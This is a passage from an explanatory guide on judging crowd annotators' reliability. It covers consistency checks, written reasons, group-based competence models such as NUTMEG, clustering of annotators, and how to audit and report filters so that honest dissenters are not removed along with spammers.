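| Constructed preference: the annotator forms a view on the spot, from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 | Ask the question better and interpret the answer cautiously |
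| Measurement artifact: the score reflects confusion, inattention or a faulty form | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words | 4 | Fix the form or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference: the annotator has a real view, which may still be unsettled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | 1 | Use it for training, with methods that preserve differences of opinion |

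The sample contains only inconsistent scores, so the single case in the last row doesn't mean that genuine preferences are rare. The researchers also had to judge whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about each exchange, and they decided that nobody could hold one about a greeting. That largely explains why they classified all 18 generic exchanges as non-attitudes. Someone who scored a greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have stopped paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, so carelessness can't explain all of it.

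These types need different remedies, and removing the annotator is seldom the obvious one. If people have no preference between greetings, the buyer should stop asking about greetings. If a balanced reply seems fair one day and evasive another, the buyer could ask about fairness and helpfulness separately. Only the measurement artifacts, four of the 44 cases, clearly suggest that someone misread the response or misunderstood the task.

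Consistency checks also can't detect when annotators interpret a word differently, a problem that the four types don't cover. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can repeat their answers perfectly, so the buyer has to ask them how they understood the word.

### Consistency can filter out opinions too

Removing inconsistent annotators can change the apparent standard of harm as well as the reliability of the data. In PluriHarms, annotators who were more inconsistent tended to rate content as less harmful (*r* = −0.65, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The more consistent half rated content 13 points higher on average than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the more inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

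The researchers used a different measure of inconsistency here. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation they would expect in a random set of the same annotator's ratings:

inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / average variance in random sets of the same size

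A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do overall. A careful annotator can have a ratio this high, because prompts on the same theme aren't equally harmful. Suppose Maria gives every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 40, while Tom gives requests for safety advice 20 and requests for harmful instructions 90, whatever the theme. Maria's ratio is 0 and Tom's is about 1, although both apply a clear rule. The correlation may therefore partly reflect whether annotators judge the topic or the request.

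The flipped verdicts are also hard to interpret. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 verdicts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The researchers don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. They also didn't test whether filtering or weighting by consistency leads to a better reward model.

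Inconsistency varied gradually across annotators, with no clear gap between reliable and unreliable ones, so any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary. Age, education, politics and other personal characteristics hardly predicted inconsistency. A buyer who checked only whether the filter removed similar shares of each demographic group could miss that it was removing the more permissive raters.

*ARTICLE* measures consistency without repeating any items. A language model reads ten of an annotator's labels and predicts the rest. The method removes the annotator if the model's F1 score, a measure of prediction accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, falls below a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.45, it kept about 70% of annotators in one dataset of offensive comments and 55% in another. The model then predicted each political group's combined labels better than it did after a CrowdTruth filter. For Democrats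 in the second dataset, its F1 score was 0.616 after *ARTICLE* and 0.449 after CrowdTruth. This comparison favours *ARTICLE*, because the same model first selects the annotators whose labels it predicts well. In the first dataset, each annotator labelled sets of 20 comments, so a person with only one set would pass or fail on ten predictions. The method can also remove someone whose views are coherent but hard for the model to predict. *ARTICLE* acknowledges that the method can't reliably separate justified disagreement from inconsistency.

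### Asking annotators for their reasons

Written reasons take more time than the other checks, but they give the buyer something to judge besides the label, as the written answers did in the survey by Huang and colleagues. An honest person who writes poorly or works in a second language may give reasons that look careless, so the buyer should ignore spelling and judge whether a reason refers to the item. Spammers can now have a chatbot write plausible reasons.

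Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues used annotators' reasons to separate mistakes from valid disagreement. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of short texts by whether the first text made the second true, made it false or left the question open. They could choose more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, the same four annotators judged whether each of the 1,933 reasons, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

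In one example, the first text said that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second said that they could cost as much as $5. One annotator answered that the second text was false because the first mentioned cents. On seeing this reason again, the annotator rejected it and so withdrew the label. Two of the other three annotators accepted the reason, so a vote among them would have kept the mistaken label. Two annotators had answered that the second text could be true or false, because the first gave only the lowest price, and all four accepted their reasons.

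On a second look, annotators accepted 89% of their own reasons, but 188 of the 500 items (38%) had at least one label that they no longer supported. After Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed those labels, the items still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so much of the disagreement remained.

The researchers then tested how well other methods could find the same errors. Each method ranked the labels from most to least suspicious, and the researchers counted the errors among the top 100.

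| Method of ranking | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| How few of 100 crowd annotators had chosen the label | 35 |
| How few times the other three annotators had accepted its reasons | 47 |
| GPT-4's judgment of the reasons | 46 |

Three trained people who had read the reasons found more errors than were found by counting 100 people's answers. GPT-4, a leading language model of 2023, did almost as well, and newer models may do better. But even in the best ranking, more than half of the labels ranked most likely to be errors were not errors by the study's definition, so removing those labels automatically would have discarded many valid answers.

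Each annotator spent about 41 hours on the 500 items, 26 on the labels and reasons and 15 on the judgments. The annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, and the items came from a collection chosen for disagreement, so the error rate may differ elsewhere. Chew and colleagues later reanalysed these data and found that item difficulty, the annotator's tendencies and temporary circumstances all contributed to the errors.

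A buyer would need to change the method for a question of taste. Seeing everyone else's reasons can help an annotator notice a misread sentence, but it can also pressure a dissenter to conform. The buyer could show annotators only their own reasons and ask whether these still describe their reaction. Someone who wrote that a joke mocks her religion may stand by that reason even if nobody else was offended.

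### A working order of checks

Every one of these checks sometimes flags an honest annotator, so a buyer should require two independent signs of carelessness before removing anyone. Suppose each annotator says whether 400 jokes are offensive. The buyer could proceed as follows:

1. Before the job starts, add five questions about what the jokes say, and repeat 20 jokes at least 20 items apart. Randomly switch the positions of the two answer buttons.
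2. Count one sign if the annotator misses two or more of the five questions.
3. Count one sign if many answers came faster than anyone could have read the joke.
4. Count one sign if the annotator pressed the button on one side, or followed a pattern of sides, much more often than chance would explain.
5. Count one sign if the annotator gave different answers to six or more of the 20 repeated jokes.
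6. If there are two signs, read some of the annotator's work and ask for reasons on a few jokes before deciding.

Requiring two signs of carelessness instead of one protects careful annotators. A careful annotator has about a 2% chance of missing two of the five questions, as calculated above, and about a 1% chance of failing the repeated jokes. If the time and button checks each wrongly flag 1%, about 52 in every 1,000 careful annotators will show at least one sign, but only about one will show two. This assumes that honest mistakes on different checks are unrelated.

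The assumption fails when two signs have the same cause. Missing a question and answering it too quickly may both come from a single lapse of attention, so the buyer should look for the two signs in different parts of the work. Repeated and reworded items both measure consistency, so they should count as one sign. Otherwise the rule could remove people with unsettled or unusually permissive views without evidence that they didn't read the jokes.

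| Annotator | Likely signs | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random, quickly | Missed questions, speed, changed answers | Remove after review |
| Always presses the left button, slowly | Missed questions, button pattern, changed answers | Remove after review |
| Always answers "not offensive" without reading | Missed questions, speed | Remove after review |
| Reads every joke and often disagrees with the majority | None | Keep |
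| Reads every joke but has no settled view of many | Changed answers | Keep |
| Reads unusually fast | Speed | Keep |
| Works carefully for 300 jokes, then rushes | Speed and missed questions near the end | Keep the first 300 answers |

Switching the buttons makes the slow spammer easier to catch. Someone who always presses the left button will sometimes give the same joke different labels, and so fail the repeated items as well as the button check. But a spammer who always picks "not offensive" will pass both checks, so the buyer also needs questions about what the jokes say.

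Someone who gives every joke to a chatbot and waits before answering may show no signs of carelessness. The buyer could ask that person to explain a few answers in a live conversation, but interviewing everyone would cost too much, so a small random sample makes sense. If the buyer instead chose people who disagreed with the majority, dissenters would face more checks than everyone else and would be more likely to lose their place over an honest mistake.

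## Measuring competence within groups that disagree

Timing records, repeated items and written reasons cost money to collect, and a buyer with an old dataset may have none of them. Agreement can be measured whenever several people have labelled the same items. A buyer can still use it on a question of taste by comparing each annotator only with people who share her views, though it is hard to find out who those people are. In the earlier example with 70 annotators of one taste and 30 of another, comparing annotators within each group would give honest annotators on both sides a MACE competence score of 0.90, while someone who clicked at random would still score about 0.

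### One true label for each group

NUTMEG, the model by Ivey and colleagues, changes one assumption of MACE. Every annotator belongs to a group, such as an age band, and each item has a separate true label for each group. An annotator who does the task gives her own group's label. The rest is as in MACE: annotator *j* does the task with probability θⱼ, the competence score, and otherwise draws an answer from a personal spamming distribution, ξⱼ. The probability of the whole dataset is

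P(all answers) = Π(groups) Πᵢ Σₜ (1/*K*) × Π(*j* in group) (θⱼ × [*a*ᵢⱼ = *t*] + (1 − θⱼ) × ξⱼ(*a*ᵢⱼ))

where *K* is the number of possible labels. If there is only one group, the first product has a single term and the formula is the same as MACE's.

Suppose three younger annotators call a joke harmless and two older ones call it offensive, and each of the five gives the true label 90% of the time. MACE estimates a single label and gives "offensive" a probability of 10%, so it treats the two older annotators as probably wrong. NUTMEG gives "harmless" a probability of 99.9% for the younger group and "offensive" 98.8% for the older group, and the disagreement lowers nobody's competence score.

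Each annotator appears in only one group's part of NUTMEG's formula, so fitting NUTMEG is essentially the same as running MACE on each group separately, which a buyer can do with ordinary MACE software. One group's answers therefore don't help to score another group's annotators, even if the two groups agree about nearly everything. If the groups have the same opinions, splitting them only leaves less data for judging each annotator.

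NUTMEG also estimates how a group would label an item that nobody in the group has labelled. It finds other items that received the same inferred labels from the remaining groups, and averages the missing group's label probabilities on them. If no older person labelled a joke that younger people found harmless, and older people found 30% of such jokes offensive, the estimated probability that they would find this one offensive is about 30%.

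### Tests on simulated annotators

Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each of the 500 items had two possible labels and received five answers. The researchers varied the share of contested items from none to all, and the average rate of spamming from 0 to 25%.

As the share of contested items rose, majority vote, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two related models became worse at recovering the minority's opinions, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. NUTMEG's competence scores correlated with the annotators' true competence at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

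These figures come from favourable conditions. NUTMEG's input included each person's group, and everyone in a group who did the task gave the same answer. The averages also include runs in which the groups disagreed about most or all of the items, where MACE performs worst. Simulated spammers answered at random, so the results don't show how well NUTMEG detects people who repeat one answer. When the groups rarely disagreed, NUTMEG overestimated how often they did, so a buyer could mistake some spam for a difference of opinion.

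In another simulation, Ivey and colleagues varied the size of the minority and the number of answers per item. The groups disagreed on 20% of items and the spamming rate was 10%. The table gives NUTMEG's accuracy in recovering the minority's opinions.

| Answers per item | Minority is 10% of annotators | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% | 91% |
| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 98% |
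| 9 | 82% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

A group that makes up 30% of the annotators needs five answers per item for 92% accuracy. A 10% group would need more than 15. Accuracy depends on how many answers come from the group itself. An item gets an average of 1.5 answers from the group if it has 15 answers and the group is 10% of the crowd, five answers and the group is 30%, or three answers and the group is 50%. Accuracy is close to 90% in all three cases.

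With three or five answers per item, NUTMEG matched the 10% group's opinions less often than copying the larger group's labels would have. Because the groups agreed on 80% of items, copying would have matched the smaller group's opinion about 80% of the time. Copying would never reveal a contested item, but a buyer with so few answers from a group can't measure its opinions reliably by either method.

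Ivey and colleagues recommend making sure that each group covers enough items, rather than just buying more answers. Under random assignment, about a fifth of items would have no answer from a 10% minority, even with 15 answers per item. A buyer who knows the groups in advance can send every item to at least two members of the smallest group, which costs much less than buying more answers at random.

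### Tests on emails and Reddit comments

Ivey and colleagues tested whether NUTMEG's labels help train a better model, using POPQUORN, a dataset in which people rated the politeness of emails and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. They divided annotators by one characteristic at a time (age, gender, race or education) and ran NUTMEG on each division. They then trained a language model with a separate output for each group.

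The researchers compared the model's predictions with the full range of answers from annotators whose ratings were not used in training. Their measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the predicted and actual shares of each answer are the same. On politeness, the NUTMEG version was significantly closer to the groups' answers than versions trained on majority labels, MACE labels or every annotator's raw answers, except when annotators were grouped by race. On offensiveness, no method was significantly better than any other.

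The politeness result is promising, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of the competence scores. The models trained on majority and MACE labels had one output, so they had to make the same prediction for every group. NUTMEG's version may have done better only because it could make different predictions for different groups. A majority vote within each group, followed by the same training, would have been a fairer comparison.

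Ivey and colleagues suggest that offensiveness didn't vary systematically by group. Some comments were ambiguous, such as "What a gem!", which could be sincere or sarcastic. Others depended on whether the reader minds swearing in a compliment, and people of the same age or gender can differ about that. The researchers left out any group that had supplied 5% or less of the annotations, so the test doesn't cover the smallest minorities.

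### When declared groups don't match opinions

Comparing annotators within groups protects a dissenter only if most of her group agrees with her. Suppose the 30 annotators with the less common taste make up 30% of the men and 30% of the women. Dividing the crowd by gender then leaves their scores as low as before.

Dividing the annotators by age might work better. Suppose 24 of the 30 dissenters are among the 40 younger annotators and the other six are among the 60 older ones. The younger group's inferred labels then follow the less common taste, so those 24 people get high scores. But the 16 younger annotators with the more common taste get low scores, as do the six older dissenters. The number of honest people who look unreliable falls from 30 to 22, and 16 of those 22 had good scores before the buyer divided the crowd.

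In practice, demographics are often a poor guide to an individual's answers. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, studied 111,780 judgments by 5,002 people of whether online comments were toxic. The fallacy in the title is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. The researchers took a model with a separate output for each annotator and added layers shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people among the groups.

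| Annotators | No group information | Real gender groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |

The scores are macro-F1, which is the F1 score averaged over the labels, on a scale from 0 to 100. The real groups gave no significant improvement over the original model or the shuffled groups on any of the four characteristics. That might only mean that group information is redundant once a model has a person's own answers.

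In a later study, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 to predict individual annotators' answers on five tasks, including the POPQUORN ratings of politeness and offensiveness. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education to the text barely improved predictions for people whose answers the model had never seen. It helped somewhat for annotators already in the training data, but an arbitrary identity number helped much more. The demographic details mainly helped with people who had an unusual combination of characteristics, which the model could use to identify them.

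These findings are compatible with NUTMEG's success on politeness, because a group's average is easier to predict than one member's answer. If 40% of women and 30% of men find an email rude, a model can learn the ten-point gap. But the best guess for any individual is still "not rude", so knowing the person's gender doesn't improve the guess. NUTMEG would infer the label "not rude" for both groups and count the 40% of women who disagreed as mistaken or spamming.

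Combining characteristics makes the members of each group more alike in background, but it also makes the groups much smaller. Two genders, five age bands, four racial groups and four levels of education make 160 combinations. If the 506 people who rated politeness in POPQUORN were divided this way, each combination would have about three people on average, too few to judge one another. Using one characteristic at a time avoids this, but each annotator then gets a separate competence score for each characteristic, and the buyer has to choose among them.

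Declared groups also require personal data, which the buyer must store safely. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge the risk of collecting it but think better representation of minorities outweighs that risk. Annotators may disagree. Many in the survey by Huang and colleagues said they would lie if asked their age, and NUTMEG would compare someone who gave a false age with the wrong people. Before collecting such data for a whole project, a buyer can try the shuffling test on a pilot. If real groups explain the answers no better than shuffled ones, the buyer has no reason to collect the data.

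### Finding groups from the answers

A buyer can also group annotators by how they label instead of by demographics. *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010) describes a model that separates an annotator's point of view from her competence. It represents each image as a set of features. An annotator perceives the features with some error, gives each a personal weight, and answers "yes" if the weighted total passes a personal threshold. Large errors indicate low competence, while unusual weights indicate a different way of judging. The model estimates all of this from the yes/no answers alone.

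To test the model, the researchers asked annotators to sort 200 pictures of invented creatures called greebles into two classes, telling some to go by height and others by colour. The model found two clusters of annotators that matched these instructions. It also identified a few who had misread an ambiguous instruction and reversed their labels, so it could flip those labels back.

Welinder and colleagues then asked annotators whether 240 photographs contained a duck. One cluster picked out only ducks, another also counted grebes, and a third counted grebes and geese. The model's labels were 75.4% correct, compared with 68.3% for majority vote. But this question had a correct answer, and two of the three clusters mistook other birds for ducks. Clustering separates annotators who judge differently, but the buyer still has to find out whether they differ in taste or in knowledge.

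Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, tried to score annotators without assuming a single correct answer. They grouped similar answers to each task and assumed that

size of an annotator's group on a task ≈ the annotator's reliability × the task's clarity

Annotators score high if many others usually give the same answers, even when a larger group answers differently. This penalizes minorities less than majority agreement does. In the 70/30 example, members of the larger group would share their answers with an average of about 81 people, members of the smaller group with about 68, and a random clicker with about 50. Honest dissenters now score clearly above the clicker, but still below the majority, only because there are fewer of them.

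The same thing happened when Tian and Zhu gave nine tasks to 402 people on Mechanical Turk. One task was to count the humans in a picture of 65 human-like drawings. Some people answered 0, apparently because drawings aren't humans. This is reasonable, but the method rated them below the people who answered 65 because they formed a smaller group. When people had to choose the six most beautiful of 12 images, almost everyone gave a different answer and the groups nearly disappeared. Group size is therefore least useful for judging reliability when a task depends mostly on taste.

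Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, use a simpler method on 40 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages. They calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators on the items both have labelled, and treat 1 minus kappa as the distance between them. For tasks that allow several labels per item, they use a measure of overlap instead of kappa. They then use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the annotators into a preset number of groups, usually three. They give each item one label per group, normally by majority vote, and train a separate model on each group's labels. A final vote combines the models' predictions.

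Clustering was possible on 15 of the datasets. In the others, the same few people had labelled everything, so each person counted as a cluster. The table gives macro-F1 scores for four of the 15, including two on which clustering did badly.

| Dataset | Trained on majority labels | One model per annotator | One model per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin, sentiment | 23.5 | 24.0 | 51.4 |
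| English, emotions | 46.0 | 46.9 | 60.4 |
| Hausa, emotions | 69.0 | 66.3 | 66.0 |
| Tigrinya, hate speech | 67.8 | 71.4 | 64.0 |

Cluster models beat annotator models on 11 of the 15, and beat the majority-label model also on 11. Belay and colleagues attribute part of the gain to uneven workloads. In the Nigerian Pidgin data, one of the 11 annotators labelled 46.3% of the texts and another labelled 3.9%, too few to train a good model of that person alone. Pooling similar annotators gives each model more examples.

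The largest gains over majority labels are doubtful. A model that labeled every Nigerian Pidgin text "negative" would score about 23.7, almost the same as the 23.5 scored by the model trained on majority labels. That trained model's scores on Mozambican Portuguese sentiment and English hate speech also match what it would get by always giving the most common label. Training on majority labels seems to have failed in these cases, so almost any working method would have looked much better.

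The results also don't show that clustering preserves dissent, because Belay and colleagues graded every method against the majority label. In the final vote, two clusters can outvote the third, just as a majority of annotators can outvote a minority. A buyer who wants the third cluster's view has to keep its predictions separate.

### Rings of spammers and lone dissenters

Clustering annotators by agreement can make spammers look like a group with a shared point of view. The three accounts that copied the same random answers, and that Dawid-Skene rated as excellent, would have a kappa of 1 with one another. The method would therefore probably put them in the same cluster, where a competence model would again rate them as excellent. Belay and colleagues don't estimate competence, so their method has no step that would remove such a group. Tian and Zhu admit that their assumption about reliable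 annotators fails if everyone cooperates to cheat.

Honest groups usually disagree about some items and agree about others. In the 70/30 example, two people with different tastes would give the same answer to about 90% of the uncontested jokes. Copied random answers would match other people's only half the time, whether or not the joke was contested. A buyer can therefore check a cluster's answers to items everyone else agrees on, or give its members questions with undisputed answers. Neither check would expose the people who mistook grebes for ducks, since they could see that some photographs contained no bird.

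Clustering also requires annotators who have labelled many of the same items. In the main NUTMEG simulation, each person labelled about 17 of the 500 items, and two people shared an average of less than half an item, which is too little to calculate a useful kappa. Belay and colleagues applied clustering to datasets with between four and 82 annotators, and left open what to do about pairs who share no items.

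None of these methods protects someone whose views are unique in the crowd. NUTMEG gives her a low competence score because she disagrees with her group. Welinder and colleagues found a few people in the duck experiment whose answers matched nobody else's, and took them for annotators who do bad work in the hope of getting paid. Some probably were, but an honest person whose background nobody else in the crowd shares would show the same pattern of disagreement.

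Putting an annotator in a group of her own doesn't help. The model would have no other answers to compare with hers, so her competence score would depend on the model's prior assumptions and on how often she chose each option. Smaller groups contain less internal disagreement and protect more dissent, but they make carelessness harder to detect, and at some point they have too few members for agreement to be evidence of competence.

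### A separate model for every annotator

Some researchers avoid choosing groups by modelling each annotator separately. Orlikowski and colleagues did this for toxic comments, using a design from Davani and colleagues. All annotators share one network that reads the text, but each has a separate output layer trained only on that person's answers. Even a lone dissenter therefore has her own output, and annotators don't have to declare their age or race.

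A model with a separate output for each annotator also has one for each spammer. Someone who answers "harmless" every time is the easiest annotator to predict, so accurate predictions don't show that an annotator worked carefully. If a developer averages the outputs to estimate what people think, that spammer counts as much as anyone else. On POPQUORN's politeness ratings, Ivey and colleagues found that averaging separate annotator outputs matched group opinion less well than training on NUTMEG's labels, except when annotators were grouped by race. Spam may have contributed, but so may a shortage of data, since each person had rated only about 50 emails.

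Large crowds make that shortage worse. Belay and colleagues mention one emotion dataset in which annotators labelled from 3 to 4,800 texts each, and a hate speech dataset with more than 8,000 annotators. Training a completely separate model for each person also takes a lot of memory, 2.24 gigabytes per model in their experiments. Sharing most of the network, or adding an identity number to the text as in *Beyond Demographics*, reduces the memory needed. But an identity number provides no information about a person who wasn't in the training data.

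A buyer that wants to keep every honest view can still use separate outputs if it first uses evidence other than agreement to remove spammers. It can then group the outputs in different ways without discarding anyone's answers. If age explains little, the buyer can try another division and still have the lone dissenter's labels.

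## Checking and reporting a filter before the labels are used

Any agreement filter can remove honest annotators, so whoever buys the labels or downloads them in a public dataset should check the filter before anyone trains a model on the remaining labels or draws conclusions from them. The checks require the removed annotators' answers, so the buyer should keep those answers.

### Fixing the rule first

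The buyer should write down the rule before looking at anyone's score. Otherwise they can try several pass marks and keep the one that gives the highest agreement, which will often be strict. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* recommends choosing a target for agreement in advance, from a pilot or from earlier work on similar tasks. The rule should cover whose answers the score compares, how many items an annotator must label before the score counts, and what happens to people who fail.

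It should also set a limit on how many annotators the rule can flag before the buyer pauses to investigate. Fleisig and colleagues found that removing more than about 5% of annotators distorts the labels, so the buyer could set the limit at 5%. In the earlier example, 70 annotators have one taste in jokes (group A), 30 have another (group B), and the groups disagree on 40% of the jokes. A pass mark of 70% would flag 30 of the 100 annotators, six times the limit. If the buyer then changes the rule, they should report the results under both versions.

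### Comparing removal rates

The next step is to compare how many people the filter removes from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority on undisputed jokes | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement with the majority on all jokes | 95% | 59% |
| Removed at a pass mark of 70% | 0% | 100% |

The filter removes all of one group and none of the other, although both are equally careful on undisputed jokes. A buyer who looked only at average agreement would see it rise from 84% to 95% and might think the filter had worked.

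Undisputed jokes are those on which nearly everyone gave the same answer, counting the people the filter removed. The buyer should use both offensive and harmless ones, to catch people who always give the same answer. A gap in removal rates doesn't prove that a filter is unfair. If the removed annotators had matched the majority on only half the undisputed jokes, carelessness would be the better explanation.

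The buyer seldom knows which annotators have which taste, and so has to compare removal rates between declared groups, such as men and women. In the earlier split by gender, group B was equally common among men and women, so their removal rates are the same and comparing them reveals no problem. In the split by age, the filter removes 60% of the younger annotators and 10% of the older ones. Equal removal rates on one characteristic are therefore weak evidence that a filter is fair.

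### Comparing the labels before and after

A buyer can also check whether filtering changed the labels, without knowing which group each annotator belongs to. For each joke, they compare the share of annotators who called it offensive before filtering with the share after. An average across all jokes could hide changes, because increases on some jokes can cancel out decreases on others.

Suppose half the contested jokes offend group A and half offend group B. After the filter removes group B, the share of "offensive" answers rises from 68% to 95% on the jokes that offend A and falls from 32% to 5% on those that offend B. The average across all contested jokes stays at 50%.

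Removing any 30 people would change the shares a little, so the buyer should also remove 30 at random several times and see how much the labels usually change. On a contested joke, the typical change would be about 3 percentage points, far less than the 27 points caused by the filter.

### Reading the removed annotators' work

Someone should then read a random sample of the removed annotators' work, looking for signs of carelessness such as impossibly fast answers or wrong answers about what a joke says. If a fifth of the removed annotators were honest, a sample of ten would have an 89% chance of including at least one of them. The buyer should mix in work from annotators who passed and hide which is which, so that the reader doesn't expect to find faults. A second reader with different views would help, because a reader who shares group A's taste may find B's answers odd.

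TACRED, a dataset about relationships between people and organizations in text, shows how far off an inspection can be. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* reports that its creators inspected 300 examples and estimated that about 6.7% had errors. Another team later checked every example and put the figure at 23.9%. The survey attributes the difference to the small sample, but if the true rate were 23.9%, a random sample of 300 would contain about 72 errors, and finding only 20 would be extremely unlikely. The two teams probably had different standards for what counted as an error, which a larger sample wouldn't have fixed.

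### Trying other pass marks and testing the conclusion

The buyer should also rerun the filter at several pass marks. The figures below assume that everyone labels 100 jokes.

| Pass mark | Annotators removed | Average agreement with the majority | Support for A's answer on a contested joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 84% | 68% |
| 55% | About 1 | 84% | 68% |
| 60% | About 18 | 90% | 82% |
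| 65% | 30 | 95% | 95% |
| 75% | 30 | 95% | 95% |
| 85% | 30 | 95% | 95% |

Moving the pass mark from 55% to 65% turns a divided crowd into a nearly unanimous one. Pass marks of 65%, 75% and 85% would give identical results, because no annotator's score is likely to fall between 65% and 85%. A buyer who tried only those three might be wrongly reassured, so the buyer should also try a very low pass mark and no filter at all.

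The last check is whether the filter changes the decisions made using the labels. Suppose a developer won't use a joke if at least a quarter of people find it offensive. Without the filter, 32% of annotators object to the jokes that offend only group B, so the developer rejects them. With the filter, only 5% object, so the developer uses these jokes, which make up 20% of the total. If the developer wanted only the majority's verdict on each joke, the filter would change nothing in this example.

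A developer can train one model on the filtered labels and another on the unfiltered ones. The developer should test both against answers from everyone who passed the checks for carelessness, including those the agreement filter removed. If the test data also leaves out dissenters, the model trained without them will look better than it is.

### What published datasets report

Readers of published datasets often can't run these checks. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. In 298 of them, people labelled or wrote the texts. Of these, 156 measured agreement, 39 removed annotators who did poor work, 29 discarded data because of low agreement and 28 used gold items. Of the papers that labelled data, 46% didn't clearly explain how they combined different people's answers. About half of those that reported an agreement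 figure didn't interpret it, and none gave a margin of error.

These counts cover only what the papers mentioned, so the true numbers may be higher. One researcher did all the coding, though with several rounds of checking. The sample is also skewed towards popular datasets from leading conferences, so practice elsewhere may be worse.

A later survey suggests that reporting has improved. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. The table shows how often these papers reported some of the details.

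| Detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Whether annotators were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Guidelines complete enough to repeat the work | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Annotators' age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Annotators' political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Most of these papers still lack the information needed to compare removal rates by age or politics. The main conferences in the field introduced a reporting checklist around 2022, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that reporting immediately improved substantially, and its earlier rise slowed afterwards.

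To test the method, researchers also read 41 papers themselves. When two of them judged whether a paper reported any quality control or filtering after the labels were collected, they agreed 66% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.19, only slightly better than chance. If two researchers can't agree on whether a paper describes a filter, a reader is unlikely to be able to judge whether the filter was fair.

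Removed answers are even harder to find. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their study of spam filters, and only two had both answers from known spammers and several labels per item. Some researchers had identified spammers but no longer had the data, as with the Phrase Detectives game. Other projects had never recorded who the spammers were, and a few had removed only one person. This shortage is one reason so little is known about whom these filters remove.

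### What to publish

A dataset's creators should publish the exact filtering rule, when they settled on it, and how many annotators and labels it removed. If they used several rules, they should give these counts for each. If they say only that they "removed low-quality annotators", readers can't tell whether these people failed a factual question or disagreed about a joke.

They should also publish each annotator's labels separately, as *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* recommends, instead of only the merged result. If privacy allows, this should include the removed labels, with a note of which check each removed annotator failed. Readers can then apply a different filter or none. "Failed two reading questions" is a better note than "spammer" because it records what happened and lets readers judge the cause.

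Annotators can be identified even after their names are removed. A Mechanical Turk worker's ID is also attached to their activity on Amazon's shopping site, and Huang and colleagues warn that a simple online search for it can turn up photographs, full names and product reviews. They advise deleting these IDs before any analysis. The creators can replace them with random codes, which still show which labels came from the same person. Age, race and politics together may identify someone in a small pool of annotators, so it may be safer to publish removal rates by group instead of individual details.

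### What rejection costs an annotator

A buyer on Mechanical Turk can reject an annotator's work as well as leave it out of the dataset. Rejected work is unpaid and lowers the annotator's approval rating, which is the share of their past work that buyers have accepted. Many buyers admit only annotators with very high ratings. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, the median respondent thought 98% was a reasonable minimum.

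Suppose an annotator has 500 accepted tasks and no rejections, and a buyer then rejects 20 of her tasks because her answers differ from the majority. Her rating falls from 100% to 96.2%, and she needs another 480 accepted tasks in a row to get back to 98%. The same 20 rejections would lower the rating of someone with 10,000 accepted tasks only to 99.8%, so an unfair filter harms newcomers most.

Of the respondents, 22.4% said that a buyer had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. These are self-reports, and some of the rejections may have been justified. The survey also covered only US workers who happened to see it early. Still, how workers react to rejections affects the quality of the data. About 36% said that a buyer's record of approving work influences whether they start a task, and 40% said it influences how much effort they put in. A buyer who rejects many people may therefore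 put off careful annotators.

### The incentive to give the expected answer

An annotator paid for matching other people has a reason to report what she thinks they will say. Suppose a buyer pays a 5-cent bonus for each match with the majority. An annotator finds a joke offensive but thinks there is a 90% chance the majority will call it harmless. Answering "harmless" earns her 4.5 cents on average and answering "offensive" earns her 0.5 cents, regardless of her own reaction to the joke.

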